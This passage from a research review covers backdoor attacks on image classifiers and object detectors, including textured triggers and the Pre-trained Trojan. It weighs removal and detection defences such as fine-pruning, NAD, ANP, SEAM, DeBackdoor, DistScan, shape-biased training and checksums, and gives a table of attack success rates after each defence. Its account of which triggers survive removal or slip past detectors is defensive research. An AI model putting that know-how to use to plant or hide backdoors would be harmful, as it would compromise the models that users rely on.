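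Fine-tuning does not remove every backdoor. TransTroj, which matches a faint pattern to the target class's features, survived it in classification tasks even when users trained the whole encoder. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they raise the question of why the textured backdoor was so much easier to remove.

### Whether shared neurons help or hinder removal

Liu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor uses many of the same neurons as ordinary recognition, so training on clean pictures changes both. They did not measure this overlap. The theory that Zhang and colleagues propose partly supports the idea. They observe that networks learn a backdoor within about ten passes over the data and the ordinary task more slowly, so they treat the two as tasks learned one after the other. The later clean training then affects the response to a triggered image roughly as follows:

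change in output ≈ gradient on the triggered image · change in weights

The gradient lists how strongly each weight affects the output, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In a network with two weights and a gradient of (3, 0), clean training that changes the weights by (0, 2) changes the output by 3×0 + 0×2 = 0, so the backdoor is unaffected. This weight change is at right angles to the gradient, which Zhang and colleagues call orthogonality. If clean training changes the weights by (−1, 2) instead, the output falls by 3. A backdoor would survive clean training if it shared no weights with the ordinary task, but could weaken if it shared some.

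Clean training could also strengthen the backdoor. A weight change of (1, 2) raises the output by 3. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit, which grows with the overlap, on how much clean training can weaken the backdoor. They infer that a large overlap leads to a weaker backdoor, but an upper limit only shows that this is possible. The TransTroj paper predicts the opposite, that real pictures of the target class will preserve a backdoor with similar features. Overlap makes a backdoor sensitive to clean training but doesn't determine whether that training weakens or strengthens it.

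The limit also grows with the model's errors on the clean data, so a classifier that already labels its training pictures correctly should change little when trained on them again. A backbone that has to adapt to detection may change much more, which could help explain why six passes had such a large effect. However, this explanation extends the theory beyond its original setting, because Zhang and colleagues developed it for a network that keeps the same task.

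When defenders try to remove a backdoor without changing the task, Zhang and colleagues expect overlap to be an obstacle. They tested four removal methods:

- Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean pictures, then fine-tunes the rest.
- NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns.
- ANP deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights.
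- SEAM makes the model forget what it has learned and then retrains it on clean data.

Pruning works well only if some neurons are used for the backdoor but not for the ordinary task. The table shows some CIFAR-10 results, where every attack initially succeeded at least 94% of the time. The angle is between the average gradients for clean and triggered images, and the researchers count about 70° as orthogonal.

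| Attack | Angle | After fine-pruning | After NAD | After ANP | After SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 79° | 1.51% | 0.87% | 3.80% | 1.45% |
| LIRA (faint learned noise) | 73° | 60.37% | 100% | 21.69% | 2.01% |
| Sunset style | 64° | 0.14% | 4.46% | 16.47% | 3.98% |
| Reflection in glass | 61° | 99.87% | 99.01% | 94.27% | 27.02% |
| Composite | 43° | 91.27% | 93.89% | 94.90% | 52.35% |

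The composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, fits the theory best because it has the smallest angle and is the hardest to remove. But the angle is a poor predictor of how hard the other attacks are to remove. LIRA has a large angle and survived NAD completely, while the sunset style has a smaller one and was nearly eliminated by fine-pruning. The sunset backdoor was much harder to remove on traffic signs. It still succeeded on 65% to 78% of pictures after the first three methods, and only SEAM removed it, reducing its success rate to 0.31%. How easily a whole-image style can be removed evidently depends on the dataset as well as the trigger.

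The two accounts of overlap are therefore compatible. Shared neurons make it hard to remove a backdoor without damaging the rest of the classifier, but retraining for a new task changes those neurons anyway. The Pre-trained Trojan could belong in the same group as the composite attack, because it too uses features of ordinary objects. Liu and colleagues measured no angles and tried fine-tuning without pruning, so this grouping is a guess. If the overlap is as large as they think, fine-pruning the poisoned classifier on its original task should work less well than on BadNets.

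### Searching through several kinds of trigger

DeBackdoor, a method by Popovic and colleagues, evaluates each candidate trigger by how well it works, whereas Neural Cleanse and AEVA compare classes with one another. The defender specifies general types of trigger, such as patches, blended patterns, filters and warps. DeBackdoor then searches each type for a trigger with a high success rate, using a small set of clean pictures and the model's outputs.

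The success rate itself is hard to search with. If a patch raises "banana" from 10% to 40% while "dog" stays at 50%, the search is getting closer, but the model's answer hasn't changed. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smooth version:

score = average over pictures of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Here δ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, and λ controls how closely the score follows the actual success rate. The search makes random changes to the trigger and keeps those that raise the score. Early on, it also accepts some that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger.

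DeBackdoor caught 96% to 100% of models with a filter backdoor that works on any image, across four datasets, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean models. Neural Cleanse caught 13% to 51% of the filter backdoors. DeBackdoor also caught every model with a natural trigger, such as a green meadow behind a ram, while the next-best method caught 62%. These results are relevant to whole-image styles, but none of the eight attacks in the study uses a patch with the texture of its target class.

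The patch search could probably find such a trigger, because it doesn't require one class to stand out from the rest. Telling a planted backdoor from a natural one would be harder. Popovic and colleagues count any highly successful trigger as a vulnerability, whether or not someone planted it, and usually set the threshold at a 95% success rate. The patch that Tao and colleagues found for an unpoisoned VGG16 came within two percentage points of that threshold. DeBackdoor could therefore flag a clean ImageNet classifier for responding to banana texture, which would be a useful warning but not evidence of an attack.

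It also searches one class at a time. A patch search took about a minute per class on small images, so checking 1,000 classes would take roughly 17 hours on one graphics processor, and probably longer with a large model. The classes can be searched in parallel, which is practical for a publisher but less convenient for someone who has just downloaded a model.

### Checking the finished detector

Abbasi and colleagues caution that defences designed for classifiers don't necessarily work on detectors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) presents DistScan, a method for detectors that doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. A detector first proposes a large number of labelled boxes, then discards duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). DistScan runs the detector on clean pictures,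 counts the labels before NMS, and compares their frequencies with those in the training data. If 5% of the training objects were bananas but 12% of the proposed boxes are labelled "banana", the model may have a backdoor.

The main experiments covered 288 object detectors and three attacks that affect objects across the whole picture. DistScan classified 96.99% of the models correctly on average, although the researchers chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same models. Further tests on 360 models included the BadDet attack that creates false objects. DistScan's mean AUROC in these tests was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN, two older methods for object detectors.

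According to Wang and colleagues, ODSCAN searches for a patch of a single solid colour, so it is badly suited to a textured trigger. DistScan avoids this problem, but the DistScan study reports no separate results for textured triggers. The attackers in that study also poison the detector's training. In the Pre-trained Trojan attack, the user uses clean pictures to train the part of the detector that labels the boxes, so that part may learn the correct class frequencies and leave DistScan nothing to detect. This would be straightforward to test, because both studies use Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

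### Training for shape as a defence

If textured triggers work because networks rely on texture, training a network to use shape should weaken them. Liu and colleagues did not test this. The closest test is in Borji's *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020). Borji gave networks a map of each picture's edges as an extra input, or redrew pictures from their edges before classifying them. Most of the experiments concern tiny malicious changes to pixels, but Borji reports that edges also help against backdoors. The paper appeared three years before the Pre-trained Trojan attack, so it doesn't show whether edges help against triggers that use the texture of a target class.

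Classifying images by their edges may not be a good defence against textured triggers. An edge detector marks the boundaries between a zebra's stripes as well as the animal's outline, so the texture partly survives. Relying on edges alone also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Borji's network reached 49.0% accuracy with edges alone and 88.7% with ordinary pictures.

Redrawing the training pictures in random painting styles would remove more of the texture. If the owner of a poisoned dataset did this to every picture, the banana-textured cartoons would lose that texture but keep their outline and the label "banana". The network could then learn the outline as the trigger, and the attack would probably still work on the classifier. It might fail on a detector, where the match with the target class seems to matter more. Comparing the two success rates would be a good test of the texture explanation,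 and it is apparently easy to do with the code that Liu and colleagues have released.

A fair test of stylised training would compare it with an equally strong augmentation that leaves texture intact. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that training on edge maps increased shape bias but did not consistently make networks more robust to corrupted images. Training on stylised images did help, but perhaps only because it made the training data more varied. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise warns against crediting shape bias for the benefits of data augmentation. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) reports better robustness to misleading photographs and small malicious changes to images, but neither is the same as resisting a trigger in the training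 data.

Attackers can also adapt to augmentation. *Perturb and Recover* (2024), a study of removing backdoors from CLIP, introduces structured triggers designed to get past removal methods that rely on augmentation. Any protection that shape bias provides might not last, since fine-tuning on ordinary photographs can undo most of the bias.

### Checking where the weights came from

One version of the Pre-trained Trojan attack relies on an altered copy of an official model. Users can defeat this version without knowing anything about triggers if the official publisher provides a checksum, a short code computed from the file. They can compute the code for their downloaded copy and compare it with the published one, since changing even one weight gives a different code. Abbasi and colleagues recommend integrity checks and records of origin for this kind of tampering, because altered weights may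 leave no trace in the training data. They also describe attacks that flip bits in memory after the model has been loaded, which a check at download would miss.

A matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the publisher released. If the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, the official model contains the backdoor and its checksum will still match. Liu and colleagues did not test cleaning the dataset, because users rarely have access to it and searching it is slow. The publisher does have access, though, and could find the cartoons in the banana folder by checking one class at a time.
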